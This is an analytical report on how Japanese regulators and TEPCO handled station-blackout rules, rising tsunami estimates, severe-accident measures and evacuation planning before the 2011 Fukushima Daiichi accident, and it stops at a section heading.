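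An opportunity to reopen the question came in March 2001, when salty sea fog knocked out the grid connection of Unit 1 at Taiwan's Maanshan plant. A fault in the switchgear kept one emergency generator from supplying power, and the other generator failed too. A damaged power panel can cause a blackout even if the generator connected to it works.

The NSC discussed the incident on 2 July 2001. A NISA official told the commissioners that boiling-water reactors, the type at Fukushima Daiichi, could last at least about eight hours without alternating current, and that Japan's other main type could last about five if operators took certain steps. He said this left ample margin because grid failures in Japan had lasted about 30 minutes. NISA was still comparing battery life with the length of ordinary power cuts, and the commissioners did not pursue the matter.

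### Disclosure and Madarame's testimony

The report became public before the papers behind it. The archived copy of the report shows that NSC put it on its website on 13 July 2011, after a formal disclosure request. Miyasaka discussed it in an article he completed that October. Readers of the report could see that the group had left the guideline unchanged, but not that a utility had written part of the reasoning.

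In August 2011 the NSC decided to release the minutes and papers of its past meetings, but it did not publish the working group's papers until 4 June 2012, a month before NAIIC reported. An official in the secretariat denied that anyone had concealed them and said the staff had forgotten to disclose them.

Haruki Madarame, who chaired the NSC by then, apologised and said it had been inappropriate to have power companies take part in drafting. He had already spoken more candidly about the general pattern at a public hearing of the parliamentary investigation on 15 February 2012, where he admitted that the guidelines were flawed. He said that while other countries were improving their safety standards, Japan had spent its time finding excuses for why it did not need to.

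Madarame became chairman only in 2010, so he was not describing his own part in the 1993 decision. He also had an interest in blaming his predecessors and a long-standing habit. But the papers released four months later support his account of this case, including the secretariat's request for reasons why 30 minutes would be enough.

In March 2012, six months before NSC was abolished, its subcommittee on the design guideline gave Guideline 27 priority over the other articles that needed revision.

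## How tsunami warnings went without a regulatory order, 2002 to 2011

The NSC's 1993 decision had not considered floods. Between 2002 and March 2011, evidence mounted that a large tsunami might reach Fukushima Daiichi, some of it from TEPCO's own engineers. NISA saw part of this evidence but never ordered the company to strengthen the plant.

### A site cut down to ten metres

The plant stands on what used to be high ground. According to the IAEA, the natural surface was 30 to 35 metres above the sea, and TEPCO removed more than 20 metres of soil and rock. It put the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres and those of Units 5 and 6 at 13. The pumps that drew cooling water from the sea stood at 4 metres. (Engineers measured these heights from a reference level at Onahama, a port to the south, slightly below average sea level.)

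A lower site was cheaper to run because the pumps did not have to lift seawater as far. Heavy equipment was also easier to land by ship, and the buildings could stand on firm rock. TEPCO judged from recent local records that the sea would not reach them.

The six reactors' licences assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres, which was the highest wave observed at Onahama after the Chilean earthquake of 1960, according to the government committee's *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011). That magnitude 9.5 earthquake was the largest ever recorded, and it struck on the same belt of plate boundaries around the Pacific as Japan. The designers used the wave height from Onahama but did not consider what an earthquake of that size would do off Fukushima. Common practice abroad was to take the largest earthquake on record, increase it, and assume it struck at the closest point to the plant.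 The IAEA found that Japan did not add this margin.

### The civil engineers' method and the 2002 forecast

In February 2002 a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), a professional body, published a standard method for estimating the largest tsunami a nuclear plant might face. The method started from historical tsunamis that had left reliable traces of their height. The subcommittee excluded prehistoric tsunamis without records, and it did not state the limits of its method.

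This approach was weak because the usable record for the coast covered about four centuries, and seismologists now think earthquakes like the one in 2011 recur there about every 600 years on average. If they struck at random at that rate, a 400-year record would have about a 50% chance of containing none.

TEPCO applied the method, raised its assumed maximum to 5.7 metres (later 6.1), and sent the result to NISA in 2002. The government committee found that NISA gave no particular comment or instruction in response. It also found no evidence that the regulators had tried to set their own method or criteria, which was their job. NAIIC was harsher, describing an unclear process with "improper involvement" by the power companies, after which NISA accepted the method as a standard without examining whether it was valid. The companies had thus helped to write the standard that their plants had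 to meet, much as TEPCO had written the NSC's reasons in 1992.

On 31 July 2002, five months after the JSCE published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a forecast of "tsunami earthquakes" along the Japan Trench, the deep seabed boundary off the Pacific coast. These earthquakes raise much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. The headquarters warned that one of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along the trench from northern Sanriku, in the far north-east, to Boso, near Tokyo. That stretch includes the sea off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded such an earthquake. In its calculations with the JSCE method, TEPCO assumed that none would occur there.

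Seismologists disagreed about the forecast. The chapter *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* in the government committee's final report draws on interviews with several of them about what the field had believed before 2011. Most had expected earthquakes to repeat past patterns, and many accepted a theory that magnitude 9 earthquakes needed a young, light plate, unlike the one off Japan. They were split on tsunami earthquakes. Kunihiko Shimazaki, who chaired the national committee on earthquake prediction, thought that four centuries of records were too short to rule out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. After 2011 he withdrew part of his theory about how such earthquakes happen, because the rupture occurred where he had expected the plates to stick too firmly. No one had foreseen that two types of earthquake, one near the trench and one closer to land, would strike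 together.

Like TEPCO, the Central Disaster Management Council, which plans for disasters across the country, set the forecast aside. Its expert panel met 17 times between October 2003 and January 2006. Many members argued early on for including areas with no recorded large earthquake, but a working group then excluded those areas because of insufficient scientific knowledge. The council's officials explained that they needed persuasive grounds to list an earthquake, because authorities would then have a legal duty to plan for it.

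Officials with no reactors to protect reached the same conclusion, which is evidence that the utilities' influence does not explain everything. But those officials were deciding what to plan for along a whole coastline. A nuclear plant has to withstand much rarer events, because a failure there can force whole towns to evacuate.

### The study group and the new guideline

After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, NISA held a study session with several utilities on how a very large wave would affect Japanese plants. An August 2006 paper recorded that a 14-metre tsunami could send seawater into the turbine buildings at Fukushima Daiichi and disable the power equipment. NISA officials confirmed in May 2012 that both NISA and TEPCO had known this (The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012)). NAIIC found that NISA and TEPCO had also known that a wave higher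 than the JSCE estimate could destroy the seawater pumps and so damage the reactor cores.

The group had worked out the consequences of a wave of a given height but had not found that such a wave was likely, so NISA could assume it had no reason to expect one. Yet NISA also had the public 2002 forecast, and could have told TEPCO to calculate how high a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima would raise the sea. It did not, and TEPCO's engineers did the calculation almost two years later, for their own reasons.

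One reason the tsunami warnings led to no regulatory order was the NSC's new guideline on earthquake design, which took from July 2001 to September 2006 to revise. The subcommittee responsible had no tsunami specialist. The final text required designers to allow for tsunamis that could reasonably be expected, with very low probability, during a plant's service life, but the IAEA points out that the NSC gave no criteria or method for applying this requirement.

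This omission gave the utilities much of their influence over how the new rule worked. They had little need to fight the tsunami clause through FEPC, as they did other rules, because the only established method for complying with it was the one they had helped produce in 2002.

NISA asked each utility for a backcheck, a reassessment of its existing reactors against the new standard. Each backcheck ended in a report, but without a backfit rule the utility did not have to fix the problems it found, and NISA left reinforcement to the operators' own initiative, according to NAIIC. The IAEA adds that operators had a five-year grace period for specific upgrades.

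TEPCO split its backcheck in two, covering earthquake shaking in interim reports and leaving tsunamis to the final report, as it said publicly at the time. The original design of Units 1 to 3 had assumed shaking with accelerations of up to 265 gal (gravity is about 980 gal). In March 2008 TEPCO reported that Unit 5 was safe at 600 gal. NISA accepted this report in 2009, although it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many important pieces of safety equipment. TEPCO submitted similarly limited reports on the other five units in June 2009.

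### 15.7 metres

What happened inside TEPCO became known mainly through criminal and shareholder trials, which made engineers' testimony and internal documents public from 2017 onwards. The journalist Toshihiro Okuyama reconstructs the events from these records in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of a private investigation ten years after the accident.

Around December 2007, the small group of TEPCO civil engineers who assessed tsunamis concluded that the backcheck would have to take the 2002 forecast into account. On 16 February 2008 the company's president, Tsunehisa Katsumata, attended a meeting whose papers mentioned a change in the assumed tsunami height and listed possible measures, including making buildings more watertight and keeping spare motors for the seawater pumps.

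In spring 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary calculated how high a tsunami could reach at Fukushima Daiichi if a known tsunami earthquake off Sanriku were to occur off Fukushima instead. The result was 15.7 metres, well above the ground under every reactor. TEPCO's civil engineers began to study an offshore breakwater and a seawall on the site.

Their superiors were reluctant. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department responsible for the plants' equipment and later commanded Fukushima Daiichi during the accident, thought academics' statements about what was possible were no basis for design. His deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that he had felt very uncomfortable with the figure and had considered measures against such a wave unrealistic. He also admitted that there were no particular scientific grounds for rejecting the figure.

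On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided that TEPCO would ask the JSCE to study the forecast and would keep the old design height until the study was finished. Makoto Takao, who managed the civil engineers' work, testified that he "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto had expected the JSCE to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, since nothing technical contradicted the forecast. Their group manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time".

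TEPCO has defended the decision by describing the 2008 figures as trial calculations based on hypothetical assumptions. It points out, correctly, that the JSCE's method did not include a tsunami from the trench off Fukushima and that nobody had settled on a model of the earthquake that might cause one. However, the headquarters had challenged this same omission in 2002. By its own account, TEPCO asked the JSCE to work on a model in June 2009, almost eleven months after Muto's decision.

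Seeking more research on a disputed forecast was reasonable. Doing nothing in the meantime is harder to defend, because installing watertight doors did not depend on the result. Muto also sent the question back to the society whose method had produced the low figure.

Muto's decision not to set a tsunami height until the society reported then blocked work elsewhere in the company. In July 2009 the civil engineers proposed a joint team with the mechanical, electrical and reactor specialists, because they knew about seawalls but little about reactors. The manager responsible for earthquake design of equipment asked whether Sakai wanted busy manufacturers to work on a tsunami of undetermined height. Sakai conceded the point, since there could be no countermeasures until the height was set.

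NISA did not see the 15.7-metre figure in 2008, so the TEPCO managers who deferred the matter bear most of the responsibility for that year. They did not have to justify the deferral to NISA, because TEPCO had to declare a tsunami height only in its final backcheck report.

### The Jogan tsunami and the missed deadline

A second line of evidence came from a tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in 869, during the Jogan era. It left sand far inland, which geologists could use to estimate how far the water had come. In 2008 Kenji Satake and colleagues published a model of the earthquake behind it. TEPCO used the model to calculate a wave of more than 9 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, but considered the result unreliable because Satake's team had not finalised the model.

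At a June 2009 meeting of the experts reviewing TEPCO's interim backcheck report on Unit 5 for NISA, Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist at a government research institute, objected that the company had left out the Jogan earthquake. Tsunamis were to be covered in the final report, however, and NISA later accepted the interim one.

NISA had set June 2009 as the deadline for the final report. TEPCO missed it and, according to NAIIC, decided internally and unilaterally to finish in January 2016. The interim assessments had shown TEPCO that the plant needed many reinforcements to meet the new guideline. NAIIC found that the company had made none of them to Units 1 to 3 by 11 March 2011, and that NISA knew the work was needed and tacitly consented to the delay.

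The loss of a firm deadline for the backcheck may have mattered more than any single warning. TEPCO's civil engineers had pressed for a seawall because they believed the company could not pass the backcheck without one. While the deadline was firm, it strengthened their position inside TEPCO, even though nobody at NISA knew what they had calculated. Once TEPCO could reschedule the backcheck at will, managers who disliked the engineers' figure no longer had to accept or refute it by a set date.

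In August and September 2009 TEPCO showed NISA trial calculations that included the Jogan wave and gave a height of 9 metres, but it withheld the 15.7-metre result. The government committee found that NISA did not respond by asking for specific measures. The 9-metre result was reason enough to act. A wave that high would stay below the ground level of the reactor buildings but rise 5 metres above the ground at the seawater pumps, and NISA had known since 2006 that losing the pumps could damage the cores.

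### The last weeks

By early 2011 the earthquake headquarters was preparing a second edition of its forecast, this time including geological evidence of past tsunamis. On 22 February Takao told Muto, by then head of the nuclear division, that a NISA examiner had said the agency might issue some instruction to the operators if the headquarters' announcement implied that a plant could not withstand the wave. Muto replied that this could have a huge impact and asked Takao to keep in close contact with the agency.

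So NISA had considered issuing an order but was waiting for another government body to publish something that would justify one. The wording of the forecast therefore mattered to the utilities. On 3 March TEPCO and other companies met officials of the education ministry, which served as the headquarters' secretariat. The draft warned that huge tsunamis had repeatedly struck the coast from Miyagi to central Fukushima. TEPCO asked for changes because the text could be read to mean that earthquakes like Jogan had happened repeatedly.

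Okuyama regards TEPCO's request as an interested party interfering in a scientific judgement behind closed doors. He found that the 8 March draft contained a new sentence saying there was not enough data to tell whether such earthquakes recurred. The ministry told the government committee that it had only agreed to consider clarifying expressions that might mislead, without altering the science. The committee notes that the version published in November 2011 did not reflect the request, but by then the headquarters had rewritten the whole text in light of the disaster.

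On 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake, TEPCO gave NISA its trial calculations, including the estimate of a tsunami above 15 metres. NISA again issued no order. No order could have changed the plant in four days, but NISA would have had almost three years to act if TEPCO had reported the estimate when it first obtained it.

The table lists the estimates and when the regulators learned of each. The ground level was 4 metres at the seawater pumps, 10 metres at Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres at Units 5 and 6.

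| Date | Tsunami height | Basis | When regulators knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | 3.1 m | Highest wave seen at Onahama in 1960 | At licensing |
| 2002 | 5.7 m, later 6.1 m | JSCE method | 2002 |
| August 2006 | 14 m | Height assumed in the study group's paper | 2006 |
| Spring 2008 | 15.7 m | 2002 forecast for the Japan Trench | March 2011 |
| 2008 | More than 9 m | Model of the Jogan earthquake | August–September 2009 |
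| 11 March 2011 | More than 15 m | Actual wave, according to the government committee | |

NAIIC put the flooding around the buildings at about 14 metres. This was close to the 2008 calculation partly by luck, because the earthquake was of a different and much larger kind than the one TEPCO's subsidiary had modelled.

### Probability, used both ways

TEPCO's specialists also estimated how likely these waves were. They drew hazard curves, graphs of the yearly chance that a tsunami would exceed each height. Where experts disagreed, the specialists used a logic tree, in which each competing theory is a branch weighted by how many experts believe it. For example, with invented numbers, if half the experts think a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima would flood the site once in 10,000 years and the other half think it impossible, the average is once in 20,000 years. A disputed theory therefore adds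 to the estimated risk, whereas engineers using the JSCE's 2002 method left it out.

The estimated likelihood of a large tsunami rose over time. In December 2004 TEPCO put the chance of a wave above the ground level of Units 1 to 4 at slightly less than once in 100,000 years. In the summer of 2008 the civil engineers showed Muto a curve that put the chance of a wave above 10 metres at once in tens of thousands of years, and of one above the design height at about once in 1,000 years. According to a court judgment that Okuyama cites, engineers may have known by the end of 2010 of an estimate slightly below once in 10,000 years for a wave above ground level at Unit 4.

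According to the government committee's final report, TEPCO first concluded that a tsunami above the design height had a yearly probability on the order of one in 10,000, and that the risk of core damage was therefore not high. That probability was about 100 times the one-in-a-million level below which nuclear engineers generally ignored events. It was also about ten times the regulators' rough goal for failure of a reactor's containment, which was around once in 100,000 years.

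The company also had to consider what would follow if the wave came. Some of its engineers took it for granted that a wave one metre above the ground would cut off all power if it lasted, so core damage was almost certain. With the estimate from the end of 2010, this gives roughly

0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years. This is 100 times the level that engineers thought they could ignore. Watertight doors and spare power sources that worked nine times out of ten would have cut it to once in 100,000 years without any seawall.

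TEPCO had given the public very different figures, announcing between 2002 and 2004 that the containments of Units 1 to 4 would fail 1.0 to 1.5 times in 100 million years. Like the utilities' earlier risk studies, these figures covered only failures that began inside the plant. Even on that basis, in a comparison NISA published in October 2004, Units 1 to 4 had the four worst figures for core damage among the country's 29 boiling-water reactors.

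TEPCO objected to the same kind of calculation when the result implied spending money. NAIIC found that the company dismissed probabilistic tsunami assessment as technically uncertain and used that uncertainty to postpone countermeasures. TEPCO still maintains that the method was under development in March 2011.

The estimates were uncertain, as their tenfold rise in six years shows, but that uncertainty did not justify going without protection. In June 2007 a member of TEPCO's management had accepted that the chance of a wave above the design height was probably not negligible in engineering terms.

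The NSC could have defined an acceptable level of risk. In December 2003, a committee under the nuclear engineer Shunsuke Kondo proposed a provisional goal that the health risk from nuclear energy should not exceed about one in a million per year. Kondo told the government committee that the NSC then dropped the matter, and that he did not understand why. His committee had never discussed tsunamis. Without an official limit, TEPCO could choose its own standard, and NISA had no agreed figure with which to challenge it.

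### Tokai Daini

The Japan Atomic Power Company, which ran the Tokai Daini plant south of Fukushima, knew of the same forecast but behaved differently. On 23 July 2008, eight days before Muto's decision, Takao met tsunami specialists from the company and other operators on the Pacific coast. He told them the annual chance of a wave above 10 metres was about one in 100,000. Designers already allowed for earthquake shaking that rare, he said, so TEPCO was working on the assumption that it should take the forecast into account.

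TEPCO then deferred the matter, but Japan Atomic Power went ahead and in December 2008 approved waterproof doors, shutters and low barriers for buildings containing the equipment needed to shut down and cool its reactors. The work at Tokai Daini ran from 8 December 2008 to 30 September 2009 and cost 33 million yen, a few hundred thousand dollars. The company estimated a cost of 186 million yen for all the reactors in the programme, including two at its Tsuruga plant. Another operator bought a spare motor for its seawater pumps in 2008.

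Japan Atomic Power took precautions against tsunami flooding without an order from NISA, which also regulated TEPCO. TEPCO was a shareholder in Japan Atomic Power and lent it engineers. Weak regulation therefore did not force TEPCO to decide differently. NISA failed to require similar precautions of other companies. It could have done so before the expected wave height was settled, because watertight doors help against a wide range of floods.

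The 2011 tsunami was much lower at Tokai Daini than at Fukushima Daiichi, so Tokai Daini's survival does not prove that the same doors would have kept out water several metres deep around the buildings. But TEPCO conceded in its 2013 reform plan that waterproofing its battery rooms or preparing back-up power sources might have prevented the large release of radioactive material.

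## Voluntary severe-accident measures and emergency drills

After seawater flooded the buildings at Fukushima Daiichi, the safety systems that the government had licensed could no longer cool the reactors. The outcome then depended on TEPCO's preparations for a severe accident, meaning one that goes beyond the plant's design and damages the core, and on officials' plans for the people living nearby. The utilities had chosen the severe-accident measures themselves, and the government had rehearsed its plans for residents in drills that assumed most of its own arrangements would work.

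### Measures left to the operators

Japan's licence reviews concentrated on faults that a plant's designers had foreseen. According to *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 2*, published by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, important systems had to keep working even if any single component failed. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which destroyed reactor cores, led regulators around the world to consider worse cases.

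According to NAIIC, an NSC panel decided in 1991 that operators should devise measures for severe accidents using their own "technical competency" and "expertise", and that the authorities would not regulate the details. The NSC adopted a policy along these lines on 28 May 1992 and called the measures accident management.

The NISA director in charge of accident management later told the government committee that since 1992 the term had meant using whatever was already at a plant for purposes its designers had not intended. TEPCO, for example, added piping so that fire pumps could inject water into a reactor. The director admitted that officials had not thought of bringing in equipment from outside.

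The case for leaving severe-accident measures to the operators was reasonable, because severe accidents can develop in many ways and engineers who know their plant may respond better by improvising than by following a rule. But a regulator can let an operator choose its emergency pumps and still require that they work after an earthquake.

Japan's regulators did not require backup equipment for severe accidents to withstand earthquakes. NAIIC found that this equipment had a lower yield strength than the regulated equipment whose failure it was supposed to cover, so an earthquake that broke the normal systems could be expected to break the backup too. NISA and its technical body, JNES, acknowledged in a 2010 report that there was no such requirement and that the equipment might not work after an earthquake.

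The measures, like the utilities' risk studies, covered only accidents that began inside the plant. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired the NSC's committee on safety goals from 2001 to 2004, told the government committee that studies of earthquake risk were by then good enough to use in accident management. He had intended to include external causes a decade later, in the second round of ten-yearly plant reviews.

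The 1992 policy made the NSC's 1993 blackout decision more serious, because the decision left long blackouts to severe-accident measures, which regulators had agreed not to regulate.

### What inspectors checked after 2003

Each plant carried out a voluntary safety review every ten years. For a time, regulators evaluated the utilities' risk studies and accident-management reports from these reviews, with comments from outside experts.

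The 2002 scandal over TEPCO's falsified inspection records led NISA to make the ten-yearly review a legal duty from October 2003, but also to stop collecting and evaluating the risk studies and accident-management reports itself. Its inspectors checked that an operator had procedures for conducting the review and had followed them, and that every plant had written instructions for severe accidents with internal causes. According to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, the new inspections gave NISA no opportunity to press TEPCO directly to improve its measures as methods for studying external causes advanced.

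A NISA official told the government committee that he had worried about losing the chance to examine the risk studies, but had thought a legal duty would ensure that companies did the whole review properly. Kondo recalled that officials were so preoccupied with restoring the credibility of regulation that they no longer made risk studies a priority. The stricter law thus came with weaker checks on the contents of the reviews.

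Officials knew that Japan's practice differed from that of other countries. In March 2007 a panel that prepared Japan's position on IAEA safety standards examined a draft guide on severe accidents. One of its papers noted that the draft covered fires, earthquakes and floods, while Japan considered only internal events. Japan sent comments on other points in 2007 and 2008 but never raised this difference. The IAEA published the guide in 2009, but its guides do not bind member states.

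In 2008 the NSC for the first time examined the accident management of a new reactor, Tomari Unit 3 in Hokkaido, before the owner loaded fuel. NISA had checked this case properly, by having JNES calculate the risks independently and comparing the results with the owner's. The NSC's five commissioners and four outside experts met once, in October. The experts advised the NSC to reconsider its approach to regulating accident management and to include external causes. When the secretariat presented their opinions in January 2009, the commissioners did not discuss either point.

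Atsuyuki Suzuki, who chaired the NSC at the time, gave the government committee several reasons. No new reactors were due, and everyone was busy with the seismic backchecks. Winning local approval for a reactor also took at least ten years, and adopting newer technology in the meantime could mean changing the explanation given to residents. If Japan had tackled accident management seriously, he said, the task would have become monumental and "got out of control". Toshio Fujishiro, one of the outside experts, recalled that a NISA official agreed with him about earthquakes and said the agency would deal with such challenges in the long term.

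### The lobbying of 2010

NISA eventually moved towards binding rules. It set up a review panel with JNES in December 2009. In April 2010, the panel reported on how strict the rules should be and how the law might apply them to existing reactors. NISA then discussed the matter with the NSC and FEPC.

NAIIC found that FEPC lobbied aggressively to slow this down, and that the utilities wanted to avoid lawsuits, or at least reduce the risk of them, and to avoid backfits that would interrupt the operation of existing reactors.

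Some of the regulators' hesitation came from the difficulty of admitting risk. Nobuaki Terasaka, NISA's director general, told the government committee that officials who were asked whether a plant was safe replied that of course it was. He said that if they then mentioned remaining risks, even supporters of nuclear power asked why the problem was still unsolved. TEPCO admitted in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) that its staff had similar concerns. They believed that announcing a new risk would bring excessive demands from regulators and local communities, and perhaps long shutdowns.

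The lobbying of 2010 probably made no difference to the accident. NISA planned to discuss severe-accident rules in public on 18 March 2011, issue an interim report later that year and finish the technical details in the summer of 2012. Even without opposition, the new rules would not have been in force on 11 March. The lobbying is better evidence of how the voluntary system lasted nearly two decades, since that system gave the utilities a position to defend and FEPC a reason to negotiate.

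### The American order of 2002

A ready-made set of measures existed in the United States. In February 2002 the NRC sent plant owners a secret security order in response to the terrorist attacks of the previous September. Its section B.5.b dealt with the loss of a large part of a plant to explosion or fire, for example after an aircraft struck it. The NRC carried it out in three phases:

- preparing equipment and staff
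- keeping spent fuel cool
- keeping the core cool and the containment working

The section ignored how the damage had come about, so it suited a flood as well as an attack. NISA learned of it gradually:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | A NISA deputy director general visits the NRC and hears about its work on aircraft impact |
| June 2006 | The NRC makes public that section B.5.b exists, but not its contents |
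| January 2007 | NISA obtains the material shown at the March 2006 meeting |
| September 2007 | The NRC publishes a draft rule with similar requirements |
| May 2008 | NISA officials visit again, then ask for the text of B.5.b, and the NRC refuses |
| March 2009 | The NRC puts similar requirements into its public safety rules |
| January 2011 | NISA adopts a plan to move step by step towards rules on aircraft impact |
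| March 2011 | NISA is arranging another exchange of views with the NRC |

Akira Fukushima, who led the 2008 visit, remembered the NRC offering a briefing on condition that the Japanese neither took notes nor recorded it. NISA officials gave the government committee other reasons for their slowness. They said that involving the utilities would have required a system for protecting confidential information, which NISA lacked, that they had believed terrorism was less likely in Japan, and that they were short of staff.

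Secrecy is a good excuse only until September 2007, when anyone, including TEPCO, could read the draft American rule. TEPCO later gave B.5.b as its main example of foreign safety information that it had failed to use.

The more important obstacle was probably that NISA treated the order as a security matter about aircraft. In June 2010 it concluded that aircraft were so unlikely to crash into Japanese plants that designers could ignore the possibility. That conclusion concerned accidental crashes and had no bearing on whether a plant could survive losing its power equipment. The director in charge of accident management said he did not fully grasp what such equipment could do until the first two days of the Fukushima accident. Kondo, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought NISA should have passed the information to its own safety staff, though he also felt the Americans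 could have spoken openly sooner.

Nils Diaz, a former chairman of the NRC, said in October 2011 that such measures would have mitigated the accident if Japan had adopted them in time. He had led the NRC while it developed them, so he was not a neutral judge. Portable pumps kept away from the reactors might well have survived the tsunami, but workers would still have had to move them through debris to three reactors at once.

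The NISA officials did not mention pressure from the utilities when they explained this failure. Under the system the utilities had gained in 1992, NISA had no routine reason to ask whether a foreign safety measure would be useful at a Japanese plant.

### The dispute over evacuation zones

The same reluctance to admit that a core could melt shaped the plans for residents. Authorities prepared to shelter or evacuate people within an emergency planning zone, which had a radius of 8 to 10 kilometres for a plant like Fukushima Daiichi. The NSC had calculated this radius by assuming that all the radioactive noble gases and half the iodine escaped from the core into the containment, but that the containment held and nobody vented it, so only a little leaked out through filters. It also assumed that no solid particles such as caesium escaped. Risk studies indicated that a severe accident could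 release much more and make sheltering necessary further away.

In 2002 the IAEA proposed that authorities evacuate an inner zone as soon as they see signs of core damage, without waiting for a release. It is hard to predict when a containment will fail, but operators can usually tell much sooner that the core is in danger. The inner zone was later set at 3 to 5 kilometres for a large reactor. In a second zone, reaching up to 30 kilometres, authorities would measure radiation and act on the results.

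An NSC working group chaired by Fujishiro first met on 29 March 2006, aiming to introduce the inner zone in Japan. NISA objected strongly, partly because it feared alarming residents. It maintained that a large release was extremely unlikely and would not last long, so immediate evacuation within 5 kilometres was unnecessary. It also argued that communities would have to consider moving homes and emergency facilities.

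On 25 May the head of NISA, Kenkichi Hirose, argued against the zone at a working lunch with NSC members. NSC commissioner Shizuyo Kusumi recalled him saying "Don't wake a sleeping child" and asking why they should stir up anxiety when the public had finally been reassured after the 1999 uranium plant accident. NAIIC's English summary attributes the fear of worrying residents to the NSC, but *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* reports that the NSC did not find NISA's argument rational. Kusumi's account, which gives a specific date, makes the second version more convincing.

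The NSC nevertheless postponed the new zone for its own reasons. The zone would work only with agreed plant conditions to trigger each response. The IAEA had not finished its guidance on these conditions and did not publish it until 17 March 2011. The NSC also noted that the annual drills already included similar early evacuations. But in April 2007 an association of prefectures with nuclear plants told the NSC that the drill evacuations were not based on the IAEA's idea, and asked it to change the wording to avoid misleading people. The revised guideline said only that early evacuation could be effective, depending on circumstances.

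### The annual drills

Under the emergency law of 1999, the minister responsible for a type of plant drew up the plan for the national drill, including the accident scenario. For power plants this was the METI minister, so NISA did the work. Prefectures and municipalities carried out the evacuations.

The national drills between fiscal 2000 and 2006 evacuated people within 1 to 3 kilometres of a plant before any radioactive release. Members of the NSC's working group said this was because residents would not accept an evacuation after a release. The scenario assumed that the containment stayed intact and that little radioactive material escaped. One person told the government committee that this made no sense, since people outside the site would hardly need to leave if the containment was sound.

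*Off-Site Response*, a chapter on emergency arrangements, explains that planners took the 1999 accident as the worst case. That accident, at a small fuel factory, involved no reactor, no molten core and no damage to roads or power lines. Planners also gave almost no thought to how outside organisations might send people and equipment to help a plant bring its reactors under control.

The drills also left out natural disasters. After a 2007 earthquake caused a fire at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, NISA drafted advice on preparing for an earthquake and a nuclear accident happening together. Other national agencies and local governments criticised the draft, and in October 2010 NISA settled for applying the existing plans. On 8 March 2011 it asked the Cabinet Office to raise the subject with the Central Disaster Management Council. NISA says the Cabinet Office refused because the topic was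 irrelevant to the council, while the Cabinet Office says it ran out of time and suggested talking again later. NISA was more willing to act on this than the bodies around it, even though it had resisted the new evacuation zone.

NAIIC concluded that the drills lost substance as their scope grew, and that the government held them "for cosmetic purposes" rather than to improve its preparations. Officials had to show local people that precautions existed without frightening them, so it was easier to add participants than to simulate a worse accident. Fewer than 15 per cent of the residents who answered NAIIC's questionnaire had received evacuation training for a nuclear disaster.

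### Assumptions and events in March 2011

NAIIC's findings make it possible to compare the main arrangements with what happened.

| Arrangement | What planners assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site centre | National and local officials would meet near the plant and direct the response | The earthquake left the centre without power, and it could not do its job |
| Forecasting systems | Data from the reactors would produce a map of expected doses | The data on releases never arrived |
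| TEPCO's severe-accident manual | Operators could read their instruments | A long blackout cut off the readings |
| Radiation medicine | Hospitals would handle an accident like that of 1999 | Most designated hospitals were too close to the plant, too small or short of trained staff |
| Evacuation notice | Orders would reach municipalities and residents | Many residents did not know there had been an accident until told to leave |

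The off-site centre stood about 5 kilometres west of the plant, according to the Japanese government's report to the IAEA, and the officials there later moved to the prefectural office. In 2006 NISA had argued against adopting the new 5-kilometre zone partly because such centres might have to be relocated. The centre was also supposed to be the base for measuring radiation, but ICANPS found that the prefecture could not take enough measurements. Only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed monitoring posts still worked, and its monitoring vehicle had no fuel.

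The forecasts depended on two computer systems used in sequence. The Emergency Response Support System (ERSS) monitored a reactor's condition and predicted how much radioactive material it would release. The System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI) then calculated where the material would go. *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 1* lists both among the tools the government had considered most important. According to a presentation published by NERIS (2012), a European network on nuclear emergencies, officials in exercises used the forecasts to decide whom to evacuate.

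In 2011 ERSS could not provide release data. The government based evacuations on conditions at the plant, roughly the approach that the IAEA had recommended and NISA had resisted.

The inquiries disagree about whether SPEEDI could still have helped. The government committee and the private inquiry thought officials should have used it more actively, since even without release data it could show which way a release would drift. NAIIC considered the results too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones. The NERIS presentation supports NAIIC's caution, because computer models run after the accident with estimated releases still differed from the contamination measured from aircraft. But a forecast too rough for drawing zones might still have warned people against fleeing in a particular direction. About half of Namie's residents temporarily fled to places with high radiation. Some of those involved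 had known before the accident that SPEEDI depended on ERSS but had arranged no alternative.

Workers at the plant tried to vent the containments by torchlight with a manual that was missing diagrams. TEPCO had no manual or training for operating Unit 1's isolation condenser, a cooling system that needs no pumps, after a loss of battery power. The company admitted in its reform plan that its emergency organisation was not designed for an actual severe accident or for several reactors failing together.

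At 16:45 on 11 March, TEPCO sent the notification that should have triggered a declaration of emergency, but the declaration was not issued until 19:03. NAIIC found that Prime Minister Kan did not fully understand that he had to issue it before the response could begin. When the government ordered evacuation within 3 kilometres at 21:23, only one in five residents of the plant's host town knew about the accident. Most people within 10 kilometres learned of the accident from the next evacuation order, at 5:44 the following morning, 13 hours after TEPCO's notification.

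The drills did have some value. Fukushima Prefecture could not tell what the central government was doing, so it ordered an evacuation within 2 kilometres based on its earlier training, about half an hour before the national order. But the evacuation zone grew to 20 kilometres by the end of the next day.

### Why the drills did not reveal the faults

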